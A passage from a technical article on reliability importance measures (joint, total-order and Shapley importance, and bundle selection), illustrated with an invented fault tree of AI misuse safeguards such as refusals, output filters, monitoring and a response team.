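| D and R | −0.02 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | +0.0128 |

Better monitoring and a faster response each cut the risk by 0.0016 on their own, which sums to 0.0032. Their interaction adds 0.0128, four times that sum, so together they cut the risk by 0.016, from 0.0198 to 0.0038. The individual effects of the refusal and the filter sum to 0.01188, but their interaction reduces the combined cut to 0.0101. The pair with the lowest DIM therefore cuts the risk more than the pair with the highest.

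The filter–monitoring pair and the monitoring–response pair have joint importances of the same size, 0.02, but the interaction effect of the first pair is less than a twenty-sixth as large as that of the second. Ranking pairs by joint importance alone would hide this difference and put the refusal and the filter far ahead of every other pair. To find interactions that could change a decision, an analyst should first multiply each joint importance by the planned changes.

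How valuable each improvement looks also depends on which comes first. If the developer improves monitoring first, risk falls by 0.0016, and a reviewer might conclude that enforcement is a poor investment. Improving the response team afterwards would cut risk by another 0.0144. The figures are the same in the opposite order, so whichever improvement comes second looks nine times as valuable as the one before it.

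### Interaction is only part of a group's importance

Borgonovo explains that the four-evaluation formula for joint importance removes individual effects by subtracting the cases where only one component fails. Joint importance therefore never measures the importance of a whole group.

In *Joint Failure-Importance of Components in Fault Tree*, Chen and Bi (2010) criticise Hong and Lie's failure version for not ranking weak components correctly, and they propose a modified measure. They are right about the ranking. The refusal and the filter would have a joint importance of 0.99 even if each failed only once in a million attempts, because the formula does not include their own failure probabilities. But Hong and Lie intended their measure to describe interactions, so this is a reason to use another measure for ranking.

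To get the importance of a pair, an analyst has to add the individual effects back to the joint importance. *Comparing with the joint importance* (Dui, Tian and colleagues, 2022) does this with a version of the DIM for pairs. The numerator contains both individual terms and the joint term, and the denominator contains the corresponding terms for the whole system. Joint importance is therefore one part of the pair's importance, and it can be large even for a pair that the developer has no practical way to improve.

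Joint importance can also describe how whole stages of protection interact. Enforcement fails with probability e, and Q = abe, so the joint importance of enforcement and the filter is a = 0.2. This is positive, so the two are substitutes. Monitoring and response are complements within the enforcement stage, which as a whole is a substitute for the filter.

This calculation is simple because the filter is not part of enforcement. Hong, Koo and Lie's *Computation of joint reliability importance of two gate events in a fault tree* covers the harder case in which the same basic event appears under both gates. The gates' outputs then depend on each other, so the analyst cannot treat them as two separate events. The paper sorts pairs of gates into three classes by their positions in the tree and gives a formula for the joint importance. A developer would face this problem if, for example, the same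 classifier both filtered outputs and raised flags for the response team.

### Groups of three or more

Gao, Cui and Li (2007), in *Analysis for joint importance of components in a coherent system*, extended the measure to groups of any size by differentiating with respect to each member's probability. The joint importance of three events is the rate at which the joint importance of two of them changes with the probability of the third. For monitoring, response and the refusal, it is −b = −0.1. If the refusal improves from 0.2 to 0.14, the joint importance of monitoring and response moves from −0.02 to −0.014, and the extra benefit of improving both falls from 0.0128 to 0.009. Monitoring and response are still complements, but the extra benefit is smaller because fewer attempts reach the point where enforcement decides the outcome.

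The evaluation formula extends in the same way to a group of k events. The formula then needs 2ᵏ evaluations, one for each way of making every event either certain or impossible, so three events need eight and four need sixteen. A term has a plus sign if the number of impossible events is even and a minus sign otherwise. For all four safeguards in the example, the result is −1.

With three or more events, the sign of joint importance no longer separates substitutes from complements. Dewan and Jain find a positive joint importance both for three components in series, which must all work, and for three in parallel, any one of which is enough. Switching from risk to reliability reverses the sign for groups with an even number of members but not for groups with an odd number. For a triple, each of the three variables changes the sign once and the switch from Q to 1 − Q changes it a fourth time,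 so the changes cancel.

The third-order term is easier to understand in a system with three independent layers, where harm requires all three to fail. Halving one layer's failure probability cuts the risk by 50%, so the three individual effects sum to an impossible 150%. Subtracting 25% for each of the three pairs leaves 75%, which is too low, and the term for the triple adds back 12.5%. The total of 87.5% is correct because halving all three probabilities leaves one eighth of the risk. Here a positive joint importance for two events reduces the benefit of improving them together, while a positive value for three events increases it.

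To tell whether three improvements are complements, an analyst should compare their combined effect with the sum of their individual effects. The third-order value is only the part of the combined effect that remains after subtracting the individual effects and the pairwise interactions.

### Safeguards that can increase risk by working

Most fault trees are coherent, meaning that fixing a component can never make the top event more likely. In a noncoherent tree, a working component can contribute to the failure, so repairing it can make the top event more likely. Lu and Jiang (2007), in *Joint Failure Importance for Noncoherent Fault Trees*, extended joint importance to these trees and illustrated the results with a shutdown system of a Canadian nuclear reactor. They found that the sign of the joint importance is still useful, but that its properties are more complicated and do not always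 match those for coherent trees.

An AI developer could create such a system by adding a router that sends dangerous-looking requests to a specialised model. In this separate example, also with invented numbers, the router misses half of dangerous requests, which the general model then answers, giving harmful help 20% of the time. The specialised model answers the other half and, because of a flaw in its training, gives harmful help 30% of the time. The risk is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. This system has the same logic as a three-component system that Borgonovo takes from Andrews and Beeson.

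| Change | Risk | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | – |
| Router overlooks 10% instead of 50% | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Specialised model gives harmful help 5% of the time instead of 30% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.065 | 0.185 |

Improving the router alone increases the risk, because it sends more dangerous requests to the weaker model. Its Birnbaum importance is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Once the developer has repaired the specialised model, the router's Birnbaum importance is +0.15, so improving it reduces the risk. The joint importance of the two is −1, so improving both reduces the risk by 1 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 more than the sum of their individual effects. A developer who tested only the router would have rejected a change that belongs in the best plan.

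Analysts of noncoherent systems often treat "the router fails" and "the router works" as separate events with separate probabilities. According to Borgonovo, Lu and Jiang do this to preserve the physical meaning of each event. The specialised model then has one joint importance with the router's failure and another with its success. Anyone evaluating an improvement to the router has to combine the two, because making the router fail less often also makes it work more often.

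### How adding up cut sets hides complements

The sign of a joint importance is only as reliable as the risk function used to calculate it. The usual shortcut of adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets removes the interaction between monitoring and response. It gives Q ≈ abd + abr = 0.036 instead of the true 0.0198. No term contains both d and r, so differentiating with respect to both gives zero. The exact calculation also subtracts the probability that both cut sets occur, abdr = 0.0162, and the mixed derivative of −abdr is the whole joint importance, −0.02.

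Borgonovo proved in 2010 that, in every system, ignoring the overlaps between cut sets gives a group of events zero joint importance unless some cut set contains all of its members. Links that must all work are alternative causes of failure, so they typically belong to different minimal cut sets, and this shortcut treats them as independent contributions. The refusal and the filter appear together in both cut sets, so their joint importance stays positive, but the shortcut gives it as d + r = 1.8, which is impossible because joint importance in a coherent system lies between −1 and 1. Borgonovo also shows that the shortcut gives a complete cut set a joint importance of exactly 1, whereas the true value for {A, B, D} is 1 − r = 0.1.

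Losing the interaction also distorts the individual effects. The shortcut raises monitoring's Birnbaum importance from 0.002 to 0.02, because it counts a flag as useful whether or not anyone acts on it.

| Proposed change | Cut in risk, exact model | Cut in risk, summed cut sets |
|---|---|---|
| Better refusal | 30% | 30% |
| Better filter | 30% | 30% |
| Better monitoring | 8.1% | 44% |
| Faster response | 8.1% | 44% |
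| Monitoring and response together | 81% | 89% |

Improving monitoring and speeding up response together would still give a developer a large benefit. But a developer who can make only one improvement would choose one of these two, expecting a cut of 44%, and get 8.1%. The summed model doesn't show that the benefit of each depends on the other.

This shortcut usually causes little error in analyses of nuclear plants. If monitoring and response each failed only 1% of the time, the overlap between the two cut sets would be about 0.5% of the risk. *Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, describes the double counting as very small for failure probabilities below one in a thousand. It can be significant when events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets. In the example, the refusal fails with probability 0.2 and appears in every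 cut set, and monitoring and response each fail with probability 0.9. *Cut Set Summation*, a page of a PTC software manual, warns that the total can exceed 1 when cut sets have higher probabilities.

Many programs offer a second approximation, the minimal cut upper bound, which treats the cut sets as independent when calculating the probability that at least one occurs. It can never exceed 1, but it does not solve this problem. In the example it gives 1 − (1 − 0.018)² = 0.0357, almost the same as the sum. The joint importance of monitoring and response becomes −(ab)² = −0.0004, which has the right sign but is fifty times too small. Bäckström, Krcal and Wang (2026) explain in *Minimal Cut Set List Quantification with Mutually Exclusive Events and High Probabilities* that the method does not account for two parts of the calculation sharing the same basic event, so it counts that event's contribution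 twice. Here the cut sets share both A and B.

A binary decision diagram avoids the double counting by splitting the calculation into cases that cannot occur together. If monitoring raises no flag, which has probability 0.9, the risk is ab = 0.02. If it raises one, the risk is abr = 0.018. The weighted sum is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.018 = 0.0198. Repeating the calculation with monitoring and response each set to certain or impossible gives the four values needed for the correct joint importance.

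Decision diagrams are harder to use on large models because they can grow exponentially. In *Can we trust PRA?*, a paper on probabilistic risk assessment, Epstein and Rauzy (2005) reported that almost all event-tree tools still relied on minimal cut sets and the summing shortcut, and that memory limits had restricted decision diagrams to medium-sized models. They designed rules of thumb for handling larger ones.

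Bäckström and colleagues work on a program that applies a decision diagram to the most important cut sets and the upper bound to the rest. When the diagram would exceed its size limit, the program moves more cut sets to the approximate part. This method works less well for strong earthquakes, which give many components a high probability of failure at once, as in a set of weak AI safeguards. The paper therefore bundles many of the less important cut sets into modules and includes those in the diagram. Each module still uses the upper bound internally, so an analyst looking for complementary safeguards should check that the program calculates their cut sets exactly.

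## Dividing the effect of large changes with total-order importance

The DIM leaves out interactions, and joint importance measures them one group at a time. Four safeguards have eleven interactions: six between pairs, four among triples and one among all four. A developer planning large changes needs a single figure for each safeguard that includes all of its interactions. Borgonovo proposed total-order importance for this in 2010. It divides the safeguard's total effect by the whole change in risk. The total effect is the part of the bundle's effect that the developer would lose by leaving that safeguard unchanged while changing all the others.

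### Why the expansion of the risk function ends

A Taylor expansion expresses the change in a function as a sum of terms built from its derivatives. The first derivatives multiply single changes, the second derivatives multiply products of two changes, and so on. The sum is finite and exact for a risk function, whereas for most functions it is infinite and stopping early introduces an error.

This is because Q is linear in each failure probability taken singly, as the case split of a binary decision diagram shows. For monitoring in the running example, the split is

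Q = d × Q(d = 1) + (1 − d) × Q(d = 0)

Neither Q(d = 1) nor Q(d = 0) contains d, so a graph of Q against d is a straight line.

Borgonovo proves the general result from the minimal cut sets. The exact probability that at least one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities, minus the probabilities that two occur together, plus the probabilities that three do, and so on. Each term is a product of failure probabilities. An event that belongs to several cut sets enters the product only once, because a refusal that has already failed cannot fail again on the same attempt. For example, the probability that {A, B, D} and {A, B, R} both occur is abdr, not a²b²dr. The risk function, Q = abd + abr − abdr, is therefore multilinear, meaning that it contains no squares or higher powers of any variable.

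Differentiating a multilinear function twice with respect to the same variable gives zero. That leaves only the Birnbaum importances and the joint importances of pairs, triples and larger groups. No group can have more than n members if the model has n events, so the expansion ends at order n or earlier. For reductions c₁, c₂, …, cₙ in the failure probabilities, it is

Cut in risk = Σ Bᵢcᵢ − Σ Jᵢⱼcᵢcⱼ + Σ Jᵢⱼₖcᵢcⱼcₖ − …

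where every B and J has its value before the change. The signs alternate because a reduction is a negative change. For all four proposals in the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, the terms add up as follows.

| Terms | Number of terms | Contribution to the cut in risk | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | 4 | 0.015080 | 84.1% |
| Pairs | 6 | 0.009098 | 50.7% |
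| Triples | 4 | −0.007392 | −41.2% |
| All four | 1 | 0.001152 | 6.4% |
| Whole change | 15 | 0.017938 | 100% |

The total matches a direct calculation. With all four improvements the risk is 0.14 × 0.07 × 0.19 = 0.001862, which is 0.017938 below the present 0.0198. The negative entry comes from two triples, each contributing −0.00384. One is monitoring, response and the refusal, and the other is monitoring, response and the filter.

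In *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, Borgonovo and Smith (2011) extended the result to models that multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that the barriers then fail. The risk in such a model is a sum over initiating events, and each term contains only one frequency, so frequencies never interact with each other. For example, if a developer counts misuse attempts per year through a website and through a programming interface, an increase in one adds the same number of successful misuses regardless of any change in the other.

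Linearity can fail if the analyst expands the risk in shared parameters instead of basic events. Suppose harm requires two filters to miss, and both have the same miss rate m. The risk then contains an m² term, so its second derivative with respect to m is not zero.

### From second order to total order

In the second-order DIM of Zio and Podofillini, the numerator for an event is its individual term plus the terms for every pair that contains it. The denominator is the sum of all individual and pair terms in the model.

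In *Reliability importance analysis of Markovian systems at steady state using perturbation analysis*, Do Van, Barros and Bérenguer (2008) studied systems whose components depend on each other, for instance because they share a load. According to Borgonovo, they extended the DIM to any order k below the number of components, but did not settle how high k must be to give the true ranking. Borgonovo's answer is to use the highest order, because the expansion up to that order is exact. Total-order importance is the DIM of that order, with the exact change in risk as its denominator. In *From differential to difference importance measures for Markov reliability models*, Do Van, Barros and Bérenguer (2010) took a similar approach for models in which a system moves at random between states.

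Stopping early can be worse than it sounds. The next table gives the shares in the running example at each order.

| Highest order included | Estimated cut in risk | Share of A, and of B | Share of D, and of R | Sum of the four shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the DIM) | 0.01508 | 0.394 | 0.106 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.02418 | 0.132 | 0.556 | 1.376 |
| 3 | 0.01679 | −0.021 | 0.352 | 0.661 |
| 4 (total order) | 0.01794 | 0.044 | 0.393 | 0.876 |

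The second-order version ranks the safeguards correctly but overstates the total cut in risk by 35%. The third-order version estimates the total cut more accurately, but it gives the refusal and the filter negative shares, which would mean that improving them increases the risk. That is impossible in this system. Adding another order therefore does not always bring the shares closer to their true values.

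Like the second-order version, total-order importance is not additive, because each interaction counts toward the share of every member. An analyst therefore has to calculate a group's total-order importance for the group as a whole.

### The shortcut

Applying the definition directly would require every joint importance in the model. With 20 events the expansion can have more than a million terms, and with 30 more than a billion. Borgonovo gives a procedure that needs none of them:

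1. Calculate the risk with all failure probabilities at their old values.
2. Calculate the risk with all the changes made.
3. Restore one event to its old failure probability, keep all the other changes, and recalculate. Repeat this for each event.
4. For each event, take the difference between the results of steps 3 and 2, which is the size of its total effect, and divide it by the whole change between steps 1 and 2. (If a change can make things worse, keep the signs by always subtracting in the same direction.)

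In the example, step 1 gives 0.0198 and step 2 gives 0.001862. The table shows the other steps, with the individual effects for comparison.

| Event restored | Risk | Total effect | Total-order importance | Individual effect | Individual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, refusal fails | 0.002660 | 0.000798 | 0.044 | 0.00594 | 0.331 |
| B, filter misses | 0.002660 | 0.000798 | 0.044 | 0.00594 | 0.331 |
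| D, no flag | 0.008918 | 0.007056 | 0.393 | 0.00160 | 0.089 |
| R, no timely action | 0.008918 | 0.007056 | 0.393 | 0.00160 | 0.089 |

The procedure works because every term that involves monitoring, whether individual, pair, triple or four-way, contains the change in monitoring's failure probability as a factor. Restoring the old value makes that factor zero, so all of these terms become zero. The other terms don't change, so the difference in risk is exactly the sum of the terms that involve monitoring.

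For n events this takes n + 2 evaluations of the model: one before the changes, one after them, and one for each event. Some papers count n + 1, leaving out the present risk. The individual effects need another n evaluations, so both sets take 2n + 2, which is ten for the four safeguards and 2,002 for a model with 1,000 basic events. Borgonovo and Smith point out that analysts already run as many evaluations to compute RAW and RRW, which provide no information about interactions.

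The shortcut gives the total effect for any model, multilinear or not, including one with a shared miss rate, because restoring an input always removes that input's whole contribution to the change. Anyone who programs the method from the preprint of the 2011 paper should use its general formula for the total effect, because the later formula meant for total-order importance in risk models repeats the one for the individual share.

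### Value when added first and value when added last

The individual effect is how much a safeguard reduces the risk when the developer improves it first, and the total effect is how much it reduces the risk when the developer improves it last, after all the others. Improving monitoring reduces the risk by 0.0016 if done first and by 0.007056 if done last, while improving refusal reduces it by 0.00594 if done first and by 0.000798 if done last.

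This reverses the ranking. The refusal and the filter are each worth 3.7 times as much as monitoring or response when measured first, but about a ninth as much when measured last. If the developer made the same fraction of all four proposed changes, the two pairs would have equal total-order importance at about one third of the full size. At one hundredth of the full size, the total-order shares are 0.390 for the refusal and the filter and 0.113 for monitoring and response, close to their DIMs of 0.394 and 0.106. Borgonovo proves that total-order importance always approaches the DIM as the changes shrink.

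Which ranking the developer should use depends on how many improvements it can afford. If it can afford one, the individual effects give the exact cut in risk from each option, and the refusal or the filter is the best choice. If it can afford three, the total effects give the exact loss from leaving one out. Leaving out the refusal would lose only 0.0008 of the possible cut in risk, while leaving out monitoring would lose 0.0071. If it can afford two, neither list is exact, because each improvement is made alongside one other instead of none or three.

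A safeguard's total effect can be smaller than its individual effect, despite the name. The total effect minus the individual effect is the sum of all the interactions that involve the safeguard. In the example, this sum is −0.0051 for the refusal and +0.0055 for monitoring, so on balance the refusal substitutes for the rest of the bundle and monitoring complements it.

*A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* (2009) includes a more extreme case, a standard test function that multiplies eight factors, much as a risk function multiplies the failure probabilities of eight independent layers. Lowering all eight factors reduces the output from 73.1 to 4.1. The most influential factor has an individual effect of −48.7, but interactions contribute +40.6, which leaves a total effect of −8.1. The eight individual effects add up to more than twice the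 actual change, while the total effects add up to about a quarter of it.

The same paper explains the shortcut as an ordinary one-at-a-time analysis run backwards. The analyst starts with every input changed and returns one input at a time to its old value. The total effects in one direction therefore equal the individual effects in the other, with the opposite sign. If the developer later had to undo the four improvements, undoing the monitoring first would raise the risk by 0.007056, and undoing it last would raise it by 0.0016.

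### Three components that must all fail

Borgonovo illustrates the measure with a system from a 1990 report by Vesely, Kurth and Scalzo on ageing in nuclear plants. The system fails only if all three of its components fail. Their failure probabilities are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.3, so Q = 0.00006. He then raises all three probabilities by the same amount, trying several amounts, including 0.001, 0.2 and 0.5.

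| Increase in each probability | New Q | Total-order importance of component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00007 | 0.347 | 0.663 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 0.0231 | 0.911 | 0.955 | 0.401 |
| 0.5 | 0.2122 | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.625 |

With all three components increased by 0.2, the risk is 0.22 × 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.0231. Restoring component 1 to 0.02 lowers the risk to 0.0021. Dividing the difference, 0.021, by the whole change of 0.02304 gives component 1 a total-order importance of 0.911.

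The source of the added risk shifts as the increases grow:

| Increase in each probability | From individual effects | From pairs | From the three-way interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96.5% | 3.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 8.0% | 57.3% | 34.7% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 58.9% |

The sizes of the derivatives explain this. The Birnbaum importances are 0.003, 0.006 and 0.0002, the joint importances of the pairs are 0.3, 0.01 and 0.02, and that of the triple is 1. When the increases are small, their three-way product is tiny, so the three-way term is small despite its large derivative. When each increase is 0.5, the product is 0.125, and the three-way term exceeds all the others combined. Borgonovo describes this term as negligible for increases up to about 0.05, but at that size it already supplies 9% of the added risk, which some analysts would not ignore.

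Components 1 and 2 have almost equal total-order shares because the three-way term, which is 0.589 of the change, counts in full toward every component's total-order share. At an increase of 0.5, their individual shares are 0.007 and 0.014, so an analyst who looked only at those would think component 2 was twice as important as component 1. Component 3 gains even more from the interactions. Its individual share is 0.0005, but keeping it at its old failure probability would prevent 63% of the added risk.

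The components rank in the same order at all three sizes of change, unlike in the running example. All the interactions here work in the same direction, whereas in the running example some raise the importance of monitoring and response and others lower that of the refusal and the filter. Components 1 and 2 also start with low failure probabilities, so the same absolute increase is far larger in relative terms for them than for component 3. An increase of 0.5 multiplies component 2's failure probability by 51 and component 3's by less than 3.

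### Why neither set of shares sums to one

The individual shares in the running example sum to 0.841 because they leave out the interactions, which make up the remaining 15.9% of the change. The total-order shares sum to 0.876 because they count each interaction once for every member, so pairs count twice, triples three times and the four-way interaction four times. Applying these multiples to the percentages in the first table gives 84.1 + 101.4 − 123.6 + 25.7 = 87.6%. The sum is below 100% only because the triples are negative and their extra counts outweigh those of the pairs and the four-way interaction. For the three components with an increase of 0.5, where every term is positive, the total-order shares sum to 2.57.

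Borgonovo and Smith give a smaller example. An initiating event occurs with a frequency of 0.1 per year, and a single barrier fails with probability 0.1, so the risk is 0.01 per year. Increasing the frequency by 0.07 and the probability by 0.08 raises the risk by 0.0206 per year. The frequency alone contributes 0.007, the probability alone 0.008 and their interaction 0.0056. The total-order importances are 0.61 for the frequency and 0.66 for the probability. They sum to 1.27 because both include the interaction, which is 0.27 of the increase. An analyst can compare these shares because they have no units, but cannot compare the two Birnbaum importances, whose units differ.

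A total-order importance of 0.393 for monitoring therefore means that the developer would lose 39.3% of the improvement without the better monitoring. It does not mean that monitoring is responsible for 39.3% of the improvement and other safeguards for the remaining 60.7%.

If the developer wants shares that sum to one, they have to divide each interaction among its members. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024), in *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence*, do this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a game's proceeds among its players. Each member of a pair receives half of the pair's interaction, each member of a triple a third, and so on. Each safeguard's share is then the average value of improving it, taken over all the orders in which the developer could make the improvements. In the example, the Shapley shares are 0.205 each for the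 refusal and the filter and 0.295 each for monitoring and response.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the Shapley value lies between the individual and total effects if no term in the expansion is negative. Otherwise it can lie outside that range. For example, the three voting filters let a harmful output through if at least two miss it. Suppose all three miss everything, and the developer replaces them with perfect ones. The first replacement achieves nothing, because the other two filters still miss. The last also achieves nothing, because two perfect filters already catch everything. All the individual and total effects are therefore zero, but the three replacements together remove the whole risk, and the Shapley value of each is one third of it.

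This case is an exception to the claim in *A Methodology for Determining Interactions in Probabilistic Safety Assessment Models* that comparing the two effects always detects interactions if the model is monotonic, as coherent fault trees are. The voting system is coherent, but the two effects are equal for every filter because the pair and three-way interactions cancel. An analyst can still detect the interactions by adding up the individual effects, which would equal the whole change if there were no interactions. Here they sum to zero, while the risk falls from 1 to 0.

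The exact Shapley value generally requires calculating the risk for every combination of changes, which means 16 evaluations for four safeguards but more than a million for 20. Unlike the total effect, it averages over all orders of making the changes, so it does not show how much higher the risk would be if one particular improvement were left out.

### Comparison with Fussell-Vesely importance

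In *Total Order Reliability in PSA*, Borgonovo and Smith (2010) describe the older Fussell-Vesely importance as the fraction of the present risk associated with an event, and total-order importance as the fraction of a change in risk associated with the change in that event.

Their example is a system that fails if at least two of its three components fail, with failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Its risk function is

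Q = q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃ − 2q₁q₂q₃ = 0.098

They first raise each probability by a tenth of its value. Then they raise the first by 0.1 instead of 0.01 and keep the other two increases the same.

| Component | Fussell-Vesely importance, as they calculate it | Total-order importance, increases of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 | Total-order importance, increases of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.388 | 0.212 | 0.729 |
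| 2 | 0.694 | 0.384 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.796 | 0.442 | 0.179 |

With the first set of increases, the two measures rank the components in the same order. Their values differ mostly because of scale, and dividing the Fussell-Vesely figures by their sum gives 0.207, 0.370 and 0.424, close to the total-order shares. With the second set, component 1 moves from last to first in total-order importance. Its Fussell-Vesely importance stays at 0.388 because that measure depends only on the state of the system before the change. A manager who used Fussell-Vesely importance to find out why the risk had risen would start with component 3, although component 1 accounted for most of the increase.

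Borgonovo and Smith also find that the two measures are always equal when the system goes from perfect components to its present failure probabilities. The whole change in risk then equals the present risk. Restoring one event means making it impossible, so its total-order importance is (Q − Q(q = 0))/Q. For the three components, this again gives 0.388, 0.694 and 0.796.

That formula is one of several that analysts call Fussell-Vesely importance. For independent events, it is identical to criticality importance. The definition based on completed cut sets differs from criticality importance, giving 0.449, 0.755 and 0.857 for the same system. The gap is wider for weak safeguards, such as monitoring in the running example, where the two values are 0.09 and 0.91.

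A later paper, *Importance measures with finite changes* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2012), groups the measures by the changes they suit. Birnbaum importance, criticality importance and the DIM are for small changes, RAW and RRW are for drastic ones, and Fussell-Vesely importance is for the status quo. The developer's four proposals fall between small and drastic changes.

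## Comparing whole bundles of safeguards

The most direct way to compare bundles is to recalculate the risk for each one. The analyst puts the new failure probabilities of all the bundle's members into the risk function at once and scores the bundle by how much Q falls. This score includes every interaction among the members. Comparing the six pairs in the running example, whose numbers are illustrative, takes seven evaluations, one for the present risk and one for each pair.

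| Pair improved | New Q | Cut in risk | Sum of the two individual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and R (monitoring, response) | 0.0038 | 80.8% | 16.2% |
| A and B (refusal, filter) | 0.0097 | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| A and D | 0.0127 | 35.7% | 38.1% |
| A and R | 0.0127 | 35.7% | 38.1% |
| B and D | 0.0127 | 35.7% | 38.1% |
| B and R | 0.0127 | 35.7% | 38.1% |

The developer with money for two improvements should therefore choose monitoring and response, the two that cut the risk least on their own. About one attempt in 263 then succeeds, compared with one in 103 if the developer improves the refusal and the filter instead, which looked like the obvious choice. The last two columns differ because monitoring and response are complements, while the safeguards in every other pair are substitutes.

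This result depends on the developer completing both projects. Better monitoring without a faster response cuts the risk by 8.1%, while the refusal or the filter alone cuts it by 30%. If each project has the same independent chance of being completed, and that chance is below about 60%, the refusal and the filter give the larger expected cut. Even if both projects are completed, they may fall short of their targets. If monitoring and response end up with equal failure rates, those rates must fall from 90% to 28% or less for the pair to cut the risk more than the refusal and the filter do together.

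The new failure probabilities may depend on the bundle. *Bayesian approach for safety barrier portfolio optimization* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the airlock of a CANDU nuclear reactor, in which a valve fails with probability 0.0001. A calibration test would reduce this by a factor of 10 and a sensor by a factor of 100. Together they reduce it by a factor of 10,000 instead of 1,000 and cost 60 units instead of 70. An AI developer could see a similar effect if cases flagged by better monitoring were used to train the filter. The analyst would then need a separate estimate of the filter's miss rate for every bundle that contains both.

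### Choosing one improvement at a time

Analysts with a long list of proposals often use a quicker method than recalculating every bundle. The next table compares three such methods with full recalculation.

| Method | Pair chosen | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of DIM shares | A and B | 51.0% |
| Forward selection: add the most valuable improvement, recalculate, repeat | A and B | 51.0% |
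| Backward selection: start with all four, drop the least valuable, recalculate, repeat | D and R | 80.8% |
| Recalculating all six pairs | D and R | 80.8% |

In forward selection, the developer first improves either the refusal or the filter, which tie for the largest cut, at 30%. If the developer starts with the refusal, improving the filter next brings the total cut to 51.0%, while improving monitoring or response brings it to only 35.7%, so the developer chooses the filter. Improving monitoring or response third would raise the total to 55.0%. These three improvements together achieve less than improving only monitoring and response.

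Backward selection starts from the full set, which cuts the risk by 90.6%. Dropping the refusal or the filter reduces that cut the least, and dropping the other one next leaves monitoring and response. But if the developer can make only one improvement, backward selection must take another step. It then ends with monitoring or response alone, which cuts the risk by 8.1%, while a different single improvement would cut it by 30%.

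Neither method can be right for every budget here, because the best single improvement is not part of the best pair. A developer who selects forwards never returns an improvement bought early, and misses improvements that become valuable only in combination. With backward selection, the developer judges each proposal alongside others that are unaffordable, and never restores a dropped proposal.

The two methods can also agree and both be wrong. In another invented example, enforcement is as before, and the developer also checks the identity of new users in three steps, all of which must work. Each step works 60% of the time, and the developer could make any of them perfect. Misuse succeeds if both the identity check and enforcement fail, which happens in 78% of attempts. The developer can make only two of the five possible improvements.

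Forward selection picks two of the identity steps, which reduces the risk to 40%. Backward selection also ends with two identity steps. It drops monitoring and response because they seem worthless at first, when three perfect identity steps would already stop all misuse. But improving monitoring and response together would have reduced the risk to 15%.

Stepwise selection is reliable in simpler systems if all the improvements cost the same. When harm requires every layer to fail, each improvement multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, such as 0.7 for the better refusal, whatever else the developer does. The best bundle of any size then consists of the improvements with the smallest factors, and both methods find it. In a single chain of links, each improvement multiplies the probability that the chain works by a fixed factor, and the best bundle consists of the improvements with the largest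 factors. Forward selection fails in the running example because the example combines the two structures, with a chain inside one of its layers.

Safety managers in industry commonly use a version of forward selection. They calculate an importance measure, improve the component with the highest value, recalculate, and continue until the money runs out or the risk is acceptable. In *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for reducing risks in nuclear systems*, Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2017) compared this procedure with a search over whole bundles for the CANDU airlock. At several levels of spending, the bundles found by the search left considerably less risk. Their slides on the same airlock describe choices that can't be made from risk reduction worth (RRW) alone. For example, the only available measure for the second most important component is very expensive, and several cheap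 measures for other components might reduce the risk more.

### When it is possible to check every combination

A list of n proposals has 2ⁿ possible bundles, counting the empty one. That is about a million bundles for 20 proposals and about a trillion for 40. If evaluating the risk model once takes a second, evaluating every bundle of 20 proposals takes about twelve days. A model that is a short formula is much faster to evaluate, and a limited budget rules out many bundles. For example, 20 proposals have only 15,504 bundles of five, which would take a little over four hours at one second each.

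Mancuso, Compare and colleagues (2019), in *Portfolio optimization of safety measures for the prevention of time-dependent accident scenarios*, searched the 262,144 combinations of 18 safety measures in about a minute on an ordinary laptop. Their algorithm adds measures in a fixed sequence and abandons a branch when no further addition could bring it within the constraints. They warn that it may become slow with more than 40 measures, and suggest dividing the problem into subsystems. Dividing it is safe only if the analyst keeps strongly interacting safeguards in the same subsystem. If a developer put monitoring in one subsystem and response in another, they would be comparing only the individual effects of the two.

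The case study is a fire at a factory in Illinois in 2006, in which a cloud of flammable vapour overflowed from a heated tank, ignited and killed one person. The model tracks expected harm at several moments after the overflow. With illustrative costs and a budget of €600,000, three bundles remained. No affordable alternative to any of them was better at one moment without being worse at another. The choice among the three depends on whether managers care more about immediate or delayed ignition.

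Mancuso and colleagues summarise such a list with the core index, the fraction of the remaining bundles that contain a given measure. Five measures had a core index of 1, so the managers could accept those and concentrate on the two components where the bundles differed. In the running example, monitoring and response have a core index of 1 when the budget covers two improvements. When it covers only one, monitoring and response have an index of 0, and the refusal and the filter have 0.5 each. Like an importance measure, the core index gives each safeguard a single number, but it also takes the budget into account.

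de la Barra, Salo and colleagues apply a similar search to railway networks, which provide several services at once. Their model accepts incomplete information about how much each service matters. An AI developer concerned about several kinds of misuse could likewise look for bundles that do well under a range of weights.

### Group versions of the older measures

Risk achievement worth (RAW), RRW and Fussell-Vesely importance all extend to groups, but none of them identifies the best pair.

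| Pair | Group RAW | Group RRW | Group Fussell-Vesely | Cut in risk from the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | unbounded | 1 | 51.0% |
| B with D or R | 10.1 | unbounded | 1 | 35.7% |
| A with D or R | 5.1 | unbounded | 1 | 35.7% |
| D and R | 1.01 | unbounded | 1 | 80.8% |

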